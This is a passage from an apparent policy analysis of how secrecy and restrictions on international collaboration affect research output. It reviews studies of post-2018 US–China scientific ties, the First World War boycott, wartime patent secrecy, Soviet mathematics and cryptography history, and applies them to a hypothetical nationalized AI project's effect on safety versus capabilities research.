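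Jia and colleagues estimated the loss of citations at about 10%, after adjusting for earlier output and ethnicity. The number of papers hardly changed. The loss was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere, which is consistent with a chilling effect. The loss was larger in fields with more US–China collaboration. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Several had changed their research direction, and some felt they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese colleagues.

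The main complication is that China's pandemic travel restrictions could have hurt the same people, although the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. Citations may also have fallen because other scientists became reluctant to cite the affected group, rather than because its work got worse. The results cover only the life sciences.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied scientists in fields including computing and engineering. It compared two groups of American-based scientists: 6,926 who had written at least three papers with Chinese coauthors, and 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign coauthors were all non-Chinese. After 2018, the China group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than it would have if its funding had followed the comparison group's trend. By the end of 2021, 8% of the China group had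 stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the other group, and these departures were concentrated in areas such as computing and the physical sciences.

Many scientists in the China group moved to new topics, which reduced their funding losses on average. Changing topics did not help those in the most sensitive fields, those of Asian descent or those early in their careers. The figures on departures are hard to interpret for AI, because a computer scientist who stops publishing may have left research or joined a company that keeps its work secret.

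### Chinese researchers and the loss of a coauthor

Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American coauthors, and had no European ones, with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans and had no American ones. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6% relative to the second's, and its papers in leading journals fell by about 9%.

The researchers who lost American coauthors found new ones about as often as before, but the new coauthors had weaker citation records, so each lost partnership was damaging. Aghion and colleagues estimated the loss at about four times the American's equal share of a paper. With four authors, an equal share is a quarter, so the loss is about one whole paper, as if the American had been essential to it.

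The paper's design can't separate the effect of the China Initiative from that of the NIH investigations, which began three months earlier. The paper also acknowledges that another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, compared researchers in China who had mostly cited American work with researchers there who had mostly cited British work, and found little or no loss of productivity. This is compatible with Aghion's result, because a researcher who cites American papers can keep reading them after relations worsen, while one who depends on an American coauthor may lose that person's help. Flynn and colleagues' data also stop in 2019, two years earlier than Aghion's, so their study may have missed slower effects.

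Classification would deprive a safety researcher in Beijing or Berlin of both American coauthors and the papers those Americans would have published. These studies are mainly evidence about the loss of coauthors, and only about a partial loss, since the researchers in Aghion's affected group still wrote many papers with Americans.

### Students, citations and fear

Flynn and colleagues also tracked where scientists went. They collected CVs from ORCID, a website where academics post their education and jobs, and inferred ethnicity from names. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, relative to other students, a fall of about 15% of the average rate. Among those with earlier degrees from top universities, the fall was 5.7 points. Graduates of American universities also became about 4% less likely to take their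 first job in the United States.

Many of the missing doctoral students went to other English-speaking countries, and Flynn and colleagues found no increase in enrolment in China. That makes it less likely that better Chinese universities explain the decline. But people choose whether to post a CV on ORCID, so the sample leans towards successful academics.

The same researchers found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 8–11% less productive than their colleagues, and 10% more likely to stop publishing. Scientists in China cited less American work, while American scientists cited Chinese work about as much as before. An American safety method might therefore have less influence in China even when anyone can read it.

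Many of these changes began around 2016, before the China Initiative. They also affected ethnically Chinese people from other countries and people without professional ties to China, and applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility mattered more than any formal rule. Because the changes began so early, their estimates measure the effect of the whole deterioration in relations and can't be used to predict the harm from a single policy.

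Xie and colleagues asked scientists directly. Between December 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wished to avoid applying for federal grants (among past recipients) | 45% |
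| Wanted to contribute to American scientific leadership | 89% |

The survey had no comparison group, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that such biases would exaggerate the harm. Scientists who think about leaving also may not leave, and the paper notes that only a very small share of the whole population had returned to China. Returns had been rising for years before 2018, and then sped up in most fields.

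Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of China's papers with foreign coauthors declined least in fields with military uses, including computer science, and most in fields such as psychology and nursing. But the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that American and Chinese coauthors wrote 54% fewer papers together on advanced uses of neural networks over a decade. Both findings can be true if Chinese computer scientists found partners in other countries. Wagner's study isn't designed to isolate the effect of policy.

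Wagner also found, in preliminary data, that computer scientists in China used fewer security-related words in titles and abstracts, while those elsewhere used more. If safety researchers similarly used fewer safety-related words, a keyword count would show a decline in safety research even where they had only renamed their work.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The best data on AI researchers cover those with papers at NeurIPS. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives figures for 2019 and 2022 from the Paulson Institute, a think tank. The 2025 figures are from Ma and Yang's Carnegie study of conference authors.

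| Share of NeurIPS authors who | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | 57% |
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 41% |

The share of authors at American institutions clearly fell between 2019 and 2025, although small differences mean little because the 2019 sample had only 675 authors, compared with more than 10,000 in 2025. The fall wasn't mainly caused by researchers leaving the United States. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, so if the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number at American institutions roughly doubled. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that two leading European universities, ETH Zurich and Oxford, also dropped out of the top group of employers in Carnegie's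 ranking.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The share who stayed is close to the historical norm. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

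A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models. Researchers who leave the United States may therefore build the models that outsiders study when American ones are closed to them.

*Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, found a much higher rate of return. It traced 356 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and 70% of those who had worked or studied abroad ended up in China. But anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to be in China, so this figure doesn't show how often researchers leave the United States. The study's more informative finding is that 145 of the 271 researchers with known careers had never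 held a post outside China, so American visa policy has little influence over them.

For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). A foreign safety researcher turned away by an American project would probably look for work in Britain, Canada or the EU before China.

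None of these counts separates safety researchers from other AI researchers, so we can't tell from them whether safety teams employ more foreigners than capabilities teams do, or lose them sooner. Someone could find out by tracing the researchers who wrote the 2,328 conference papers on safety, as Carnegie did for NeurIPS authors. ETO found that Chinese authors were less prominent in safety than in AI as a whole, which suggests that a break with China alone might hurt capabilities research more than safety research.

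### Visas, fees and conferences

One formal restriction came in 2018, when the State Department limited the length of visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no rise in student visa refusals, so the fall in enrolment doesn't seem to have come from consulates turning applicants away.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire foreign specialists. A frontier AI company can afford the fee for an engineer it badly wants, but a small safety nonprofit may not be able to, so the fee could slow safety research more than capabilities research. There seems to be no public estimate of either effect. China, meanwhile, has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants.

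Most rules of this kind affect people at the start of their careers more than others. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects that leading scientists and executives will still find ways to move, while students and mid-career engineers will move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), meaning the practical knowledge that people don't write down. Safety research also depends on this knowledge, especially in fellowship programmes such as MATS.

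Conferences have also become a point of conflict. In early 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would bar organizations under US sanctions, including Chinese companies such as Huawei, from submitting papers, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The China Association for Science and Technology responded by refusing to fund scientists' trips to the conference. Four days later the organizers withdrew the rule. They apologized and blamed a miscommunication with their legal team.

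The damage continued after the mistake was corrected. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that Chinese bodies had called for a boycott and that some Chinese scientists had declined invitations to help oversee paper reviews. The best measure of the effect will be the share of authors from China at the 2026 conference, which was 41% in 2025.

### The case for the restrictions

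The American government had good reason for concern. Flynn and colleagues, who document the harm, also write that many of its policies responded to significant corporate espionage and to China forcing foreign companies to hand over technology. China also has programmes to recruit scientists from abroad, such as the Thousand Talents Program. A House committee report, cited in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon 2026), criticized the Defense Department for failing to protect research it pays for. According to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan 2026), Washington accused Moonshot in July 2026 of improperly using Anthropic's models.

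The China Initiative is weak evidence that investigating academics prevents theft. Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative had produced very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China early. A defender could answer that it deterred some people from stealing, though nobody can count them. The dispute over Moonshot suggests another limit of such investigations, since a company can misuse a model without employing anyone inside the laboratory that built it.

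The studies measure the restrictions' effects on papers, citations, careers and fear, but not their benefits, such as preventing theft. Preventing one theft could matter more than the loss of a tenth of a group's citations, especially if the theft involved the parameters of a dangerous model. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that limiting China's access may be desirable for national security whatever its wider effects.

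Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 and would have published about 72,000 without the break. Supporters of the restrictions who want to slow China down could count those 12,000 missing papers as a success, but a similar loss in safety research would not be one, because Americans gain nothing when a Chinese company understands its own models less well.

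### A project that requires clearances

The citation losses in these studies are moderate, at about 6% to 10%. Citations are a poor measure of output, but they allow a rough comparison with the formula. If a nationalized project reduced the output of insiders and outsiders by a tenth each, *i* and *o* would both be 0.9, and safety research and capabilities research would both keep 90% of their output. A general chilling effect on research would therefore harm both fields without slowing one relative to the other, unless one depended more on foreign colleagues.

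A clearance requirement would go much further than the measures introduced after 2018, which mostly left French, Indian and Canadian staff alone. It would exclude them too, because the United States normally grants security clearances only to citizens. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, only 31% of the researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27% had earned it in China, 11% in Europe and 11% in India. By 2022 the share with Chinese degrees had reached 38% among top AI researchers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Many of the researchers with foreign degrees have since become citizens, so the share without citizenship must be smaller than the share with foreign degrees, but it could easily be a third.

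Suppose a third of the staff in both fields had to leave and then worked under the same conditions as other outsiders. In the original invented example, *w* would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 for capabilities research and from 0.5 to 0.33 for safety research:

| Who gets into the project | Capabilities research keeps | Safety research keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All current staff | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Two-thirds of staff in both fields | 73% | 58% |
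| All capabilities staff, two-thirds of safety staff | 89.5% | 58% |

Excluding foreigners from both fields would hurt capabilities research more, because more of it takes place inside the companies. The gap between the fields would narrow from 22 percentage points to about 15. The last row assumes that officials grant exceptions only to the engineers who make the models more powerful, as a government in a race would be tempted to do. The gap would then widen to about 31 points.

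Staff who qualified for clearance would face some of the pressures that followed the China Initiative. People with clearances have to report many of their foreign contacts. In Xie's survey, 84% of those who intended to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. A cleared safety researcher with family in Shanghai or a former coauthor in Paris might stop writing to them for the same reason, even where the rules allowed it.

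The high rate at which Chinese AI researchers have stayed in the United States is only weak evidence that they would stay after nationalization. The 87 who stayed were still able to publish or work on leading models, whereas a citizenship rule would bar noncitizens from the most advanced work. Flynn's results suggest that many newcomers would choose other English-speaking countries. Safety groups in London or Toronto could then hire people they could not have attracted before, though they would lack access to the project's models.

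## Scientific output when exchange was cut off, 1914 to 1992

After 2018, American and Chinese scientists could still read each other's papers, and many kept writing papers together. Economists have studied more complete breaks from earlier periods, when war, patent law or Soviet censorship kept research from people who could have used it. These breaks lasted years or decades, long enough to affect whole fields.

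### The boycott of German science

When the First World War began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with colleagues in the Central Powers, mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary. The loss to the Allies was large, since German scientists had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the separation as a punishment. They founded the International Research Council, which excluded Germans from scientific associations and most international conferences until it ended the boycott in 1926.

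Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how much the First World War interrupted the flow of research between the two sides. Arrival stamps at Harvard's library show that one German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. The share of scientists' references that went to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, relative to research from their own country. It's more likely that they didn't know about the new papers than that they refused to cite them out of hostility, because citations to the enemy's prewar papers didn't fall in this way.

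To find out whether the missing papers mattered, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had depended on enemy research with scientists who hadn't. They looked at what each field in each country had cited between 1905 and 1913, and separated out "frontier" research, meaning papers that ended up among the most cited 1% in their subject. American biochemists and biologists had depended on very different countries:

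| Origin of the frontier research they cited | US biochemists | US biologists |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 67% |
| Allied countries | 12% | 27% |
| Central Powers | 32% | 6% |

The study follows 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and counts their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. After 1914, scientists in a field like American biochemistry published about 0.15 fewer papers a year than those in a field like American biology, a drop of about a third. Italian physicists had depended on research from enemy countries more than almost anyone, and their output fell by 55% relative to a field whose scientists had used only frontier research from home.

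In simplified form, the estimated loss is

change in yearly papers = β × share of prewar references that went to enemy frontier research

Output is measured in standard deviations, and β is −1.73. A field that had drawn six percentage points more of its references from enemy frontier research, and six points fewer from frontier research at home, would lose 0.06 × 1.73, or about 0.1 standard deviations. That is roughly the biochemists' loss. When Iaria and colleagues widened the frontier to the most cited 3% of papers, β shrank to −0.78, and for the top 5% it was −0.38. Most of the damage therefore came from losing access to a small number of exceptional papers. Nobody could have listed those papers in advance, because the definition relies on about a century of later citations.

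Scientists in dependent fields also made fewer major discoveries. Before the war, each had roughly a one in 1,000 chance per year of publishing work that led to a Nobel nomination, and the estimated fall after 1914 was about as large as that chance. The estimate rests on only 234 nominees, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. These scientists also introduced fewer new technical terms that later appeared in American patents, which suggests that the damage extended to applied technology.

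The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half, although the less productive half lost a larger share of their prewar output. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, but by 1930 the dependent scientists still hadn't regained their old position relative to the others.

The war disrupted research in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tested whether several of them explained the losses. The losses remained when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they adjusted for each country's war deaths. A similar decline appeared within the United States, where no fighting took place. The estimated loss was about half as large for scientists who had relied on allies' research as for those who had relied on enemies' research, but the difference could be due to chance. The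 method cannot detect a loss that all scientists shared, because it only compares them with one another.

These losses are much larger than the 6% to 10% falls in citations that followed the American measures of 2018. The output metrics differ, but a larger loss is to be expected when people can't get the papers at all.

### American secrecy orders in the Second World War

During World War II, the US government imposed secrecy on individual inventions. A law of July 1940 let the Patent Office suspend a patent application and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, with no appeal. A year later, Congress raised the maximum penalty to two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) counts about 11,200 secrecy orders, or roughly one for every 25 patents filed during the war.

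Patent examiners sent reviewers from four government agencies any invention that seemed relevant to defence. One reviewer wrote that he considered whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information. Any one agency could have an invention placed under a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the order could end. A 1945 account describes a natural tendency to "play it safe". The orders covered radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and fuel production, which had obvious civilian uses.

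Comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would be misleading, because reviewers picked the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as similar ordinary patents, which could make secrecy look beneficial. Gross therefore used differences in how long patents stayed secret. The government cancelled nearly all remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He measured how secret patents from each year differed from other patents of the same year and technology, then checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

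Secrecy reduced later citations to inventions from companies and inventors without a contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. Later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite their secret inventions from 1945 than those from 1940. Gross found no such pattern among patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left public. He also found none when companies cited their own earlier patents, which is consistent with secrecy reducing citations by keeping information from others.

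The shortfall was concentrated among patents filed about three or four years after the secret invention and faded among later ones. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing, but that other inventors hadn't permanently forgotten the secret work.

He found no detectable effect for the contractors. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted firms, especially military suppliers, which may have kept some follow-on work going. The difference matters for a nationalized AI project because it suggests that people inside a secret programme can keep building on one another's work while people outside fall behind.

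Companies with a larger share of their patent applications made secret were also less likely to patent in the same technologies after the war, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. We can't tell from patents alone whether a company stopped inventing or began to hide its inventions. Gross leans towards the first explanation, because large companies would probably have reacted more strongly if companies had only switched to trade secrets.

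Gross studied commercial use by searching the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence comes from one company and doesn't show whether customers could buy a substitute.

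The orders seem to have protected the inventions. Gross traced new words from the titles of secret patents through the text of other patents and Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945 these words were no more common than new words from other patents, but their use jumped when the orders ended. The inventions had apparently stayed out of print, although other wartime security rules probably contributed. The test can't detect espionage, because a foreign laboratory that obtained a stolen design is unlikely to have published it. Even so, opponents of a secret AI project have to accept that secrecy can keep technical information from the public for several years.

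### Soviet mathematics before and after 1990

In the Soviet Union, isolation lasted for decades. Mathematicians generally needed official permission to travel, publish abroad or read foreign work, and few Western researchers knew Russian. Soviet and Western mathematicians seldom worked together or exchanged ideas, according to Harvard's *After the Cold War*.

Soviet mathematicians nevertheless became world leaders in several subfields, including partial differential equations. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) describes how this happened. Mathematics offered status and good pay and was relatively free of politics, especially in pure theory, where the state had no technology to control. Students could rarely learn from foreigners, so they depended on local teachers. In Moscow, Nikolai Luzin trained generations of eminent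 mathematicians in the theory of functions, while algebraic geometry had few outstanding teachers and attracted fewer talented students. Isolation thus helped strong subfields grow more distinctive but made it harder for weak ones to catch up.

When the restrictions ended around 1990, Western mathematicians discovered Soviet work they had missed. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet colleague then told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

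The opening brought both people and ideas to the West, and the two had different effects. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to a 2012 summary by the NBER, an American economic research organization. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet work became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write "home run" papers. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total American output in mathematics grew much.

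Agrawal and colleagues studied the size of mathematicians' teams rather than their output. They compared the three subfields in which the Soviets had been strongest with the three in which they had been weakest, excluding every paper with a Soviet author. In the strong subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose 33%, from 1.34 in the two decades before 1990 to 1.78 in the two decades after. In the weak ones, it rose 23%, from 1.26 to 1.55. Teams therefore grew about 8% more (1.33 / 1.23 ≈ 1.08) where there was more Soviet work to absorb.

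Their explanation is that a sudden increase in knowledge makes it harder for one person to master a subject, so people specialize and work together more. Two other findings support this. After 1990, papers in the strong Soviet subfields cited more Soviet research, and researchers in those subfields narrowed the range of topics they published on, relative to researchers in the weak subfields.

These results are compatible with the American losses. An American expert on partial differential equations had hundreds of new competitors for jobs and journal space, some of them better. The same expert, or a younger one, could also use Soviet results and might need a coauthor to do so. Larger teams are not proof that researchers became more productive. If each researcher has their name on the same number of papers as before, teams that are 8% larger produce about 7% fewer papers in total.

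Japan helps separate the effect of Soviet ideas from that of competition for jobs, because it received the ideas without any documented influx of Soviet mathematicians. Teams publishing in Japanese journals still grew by about the same extra amount, which competition for local jobs can't easily explain. The published version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect in countries outside the United States. Borjas and Doran found that the effects on productivity differed between countries, depending partly on how many émigrés each received.

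The evidence on teams has weaknesses. When Agrawal and colleagues ranked all 33 subfields by Soviet strength instead of comparing groups, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The extra growth in teams also took about eight years to become statistically clear. Other changes in mathematics could have contributed over that time, though the delay could also mean that people absorb a large body of unfamiliar research slowly.

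Soviet mathematics shows that a separate community can find things that everyone else has missed, but separation doesn't guarantee this. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles and found that the two sides' work also became less alike during and after the First World War. However, the scientists who had depended on the other side produced less. Soviet mathematicians had advantages over them, including a large community, generations of good teachers and a subject that needs little equipment.

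### A field that depends on a few laboratories

American biochemistry in 1914 resembles AI safety research today more than Soviet mathematics does. It was a young field, and much of its best work came from elsewhere. If a national project classified the leading companies' safety research, Iaria and colleagues' results suggest that outside researchers who had built on the best of it would suffer most. Reading more of what remained public might not make up for the loss, because a few exceptional papers can matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

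In one respect, safety researchers would be worse off than the biochemists, who lost papers and colleagues but kept their laboratories. An outside group that tests a company's model would lose access to that model. But researchers in countries that stay open can share results within minutes. They might also develop their own strengths, as the Soviets did, most plausibly in theory and in studying how open-weight models work internally.

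A temporary delay in sharing results would also hurt AI safety researchers more than it hurt wartime inventors. A method for making synthetic rubber was still useful in 1946, but a method for controlling one generation of AI models may be of little use to outsiders who first see it three years later.

None of these studies compares safety research with capabilities research, so they can't show which would slow down more. They do give some support to one condition for a relative slowdown, that outsiders lose more than insiders. Gross's contractors had no detectable loss of follow-on work, while the other inventors did. A rough illustration assumes that insiders lose nothing (*i* = 1) and outsiders lose a third, like the biochemists (*o* = 0.67). With 90% of capabilities research and 50% of safety research inside the project, capabilities research would keep 96.7% of its output and safety research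 83.5%. If only 10% of safety research were inside, it would keep about 70%. The example combines results from different decades and different measures of output, so the sizes of these figures mean little.

The assumption that insiders lose nothing may also be too optimistic. After 1914, scientists on both sides lost access to useful work. If other countries responded to an American project by classifying their own research, American insiders would lose access to some of the work they can now read. If insiders lost 20%, outsiders still lost a third, and half of safety research were inside, capabilities research would keep 78.7% and safety research 73.5%. The gap would shrink from about 13 percentage points to about 5.

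The historical studies also don't show whether outsiders in the two fields would lose equally. Fewer people do capabilities research outside the companies, but those who do may rely just as heavily on the companies' published methods. Researchers could estimate this dependence with Iaria and colleagues' approach, calculating the share of each field's references that go to leading work from the companies. They would also have to record which models each paper uses, since references don't show that.

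## Cryptography under secrecy and in the open

In cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, a secret community and an open one worked on the same problems for decades. The secret community was mainly government agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, and the open one was academics and companies. The agencies have since declassified some of their work, so historians can sometimes tell who discovered what first.

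Cryptography also resembles AI safety because much of the work in both fields is looking for weaknesses. Mathematicians can't prove that the codes in everyday use are secure, so people trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed. But knowing about a weakness can help a spy read messages as well as help a designer repair the code, so governments have reasons both to publish weaknesses and to hide them.

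### Two discoveries of public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces needed vast numbers of keys and struggled to distribute them. Public-key encryption solves this problem by giving the recipient two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it.

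James Ellis was the first to realize that people could communicate securely without sharing a key if the recipient took part in the encryption. He worked for CESG, the part of GCHQ that made codes for the British government. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he credits a wartime Bell Telephone report about secure phone calls with giving him the idea. In the method it described, the person receiving the call adds noise to the line, which drowns out the speaker for any eavesdropper, and then subtracts the noise. In January 1970 Ellis proved that digital messages could also be secured without a shared key, but his proof relied on impossibly large tables.

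Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a practical method in November 1973. With tiny numbers, the method in Cocks's *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* works like this:

1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 5 and 7, keeps them secret and announces their product, 35.
2. The sender's message is the number 2. The sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 18.
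3. The recipient uses the two primes to work out which power reverses this step. Here it is 11. Raising 18 to the 11th power and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

An eavesdropper sees 35 and 18 but needs 5 and 7. Factoring 35 is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two primes with hundreds of digits.

A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared secret key by exchanging messages in public. Suppose they agree openly on the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 7, divides 3⁷ by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. The other secretly picks 6, divides 3⁶ by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The first person then divides 15⁷ by 17, the second divides 11⁶ by 17, and both get a remainder of 8, which is their shared key and which neither of them sent.

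Academics made the same discoveries independently. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and the same key exchange Williamson had found. They also proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the method now called RSA, which includes Cocks's method as a special case. GCHQ revealed its own work only in 1997. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe GCHQ's claims, but Campbell (1999) reports in *Going to war over prime numbers* that CESG wouldn't let historians see the original papers.

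The secret discovery led to very little. In August 1976 Williamson, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he couldn't prove that his method was secure. He wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell points out that Williamson couldn't consult the world's best mathematicians, as an academic could have. In the formula used earlier, insiders' output, *i*, was lower here because they had no contact with outsiders.

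The open discovery produced a new field of research and, according to the US government paper *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. It also helped with arms control. Campbell describes how a leading American designer of treaty verification systems first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and immediately started work on them. By 1986, American monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site was using RSA.

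Secrecy may not be the only reason GCHQ did so little with its lead. Williamson's 1976 note was partly a response to calculations of how fast and expensive the equipment would be, and computers were becoming cheaper around the time the academics published. Still, Ellis told Diffie that the outsiders had done more with the idea, according to Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019).

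Ellis defended the secrecy, writing that most scientists want to publish first but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it. That is a good argument for hiding which code an army uses, but a much weaker one for hiding a method like public-key encryption, which remains secure when everyone knows how it works. LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists* gives another reason for the secrecy, that Britain wanted to hide how closely GCHQ worked with the NSA. If so, GCHQ withheld a useful method for reasons unrelated to any danger in the method.

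### The Data Encryption Standard

The best case for secrecy is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed, the US government adopted in 1977, and banks around the world later relied on. DES cuts a message into 64-bit blocks and scrambles each block in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In every round, small tables called S-boxes replace one group of bits with another. IBM published the tables but not the reasons for choosing them. Because the NSA had advised on the design, many academics suspected that it had hidden a weakness in the tables.

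The explanation became public after outsiders discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in the same few bits. Mixing in the key changes both messages of a pair in the same way, so the difference between them stays the same. The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. The attacker traces the most likely changes through most of the rounds to predict the resulting difference, then guesses part of the last round's key. The right guess gives the predicted difference more often than wrong ones do.

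If a difference has probability *p* of changing as predicted in each round, the number of pairs needed over *r* rounds is roughly

pairs ≈ 1 / pʳ

With invented values of *p* = 1/2 and *r* = 15, the attacker needs about 33,000 pairs. If better S-boxes reduce *p* to 1/4, the attacker needs about a billion. Small changes to the S-boxes can therefore determine whether an attack is practical.

The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. It broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Even their improved 1992 version needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break full DES. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a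 powerful technique for breaking other ciphers.

The insiders were thus about 16 years ahead on a serious safety problem, and they protected DES users while keeping it secret. Those users benefited from the stronger tables without knowing why they were stronger. But people who designed their own ciphers got no warning. In 1987 engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, and differential cryptanalysis soon broke it. If IBM had published what it knew, NTT's engineers could have tested FEAL against the attack before releasing it.

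The NSA also weakened DES by pressing for a short key. According to a declassified agency history, it tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so going from 64 to 56 reduced that number by a factor of 256. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

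Outsiders also found an attack that the designers had apparently not prepared for. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which exploits slight statistical links between a message, its encrypted form and the key. It needed fewer messages than the differential attack, and Matsui used it to recover a DES key the following year.

### The NSA's dispute with academics

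In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing work on encryption, or presenting it at international conferences, might break arms export laws. Meyer turned out to work for the NSA, though a Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

The letter caused delay and anxiety but stopped very little. MIT paused mailing copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers considered the risk. At a conference that October, Hellman presented work by two of his students because Stanford's lawyer thought a tenured professor would be easier to defend. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to censor academic work on cryptography would be unconstitutional.

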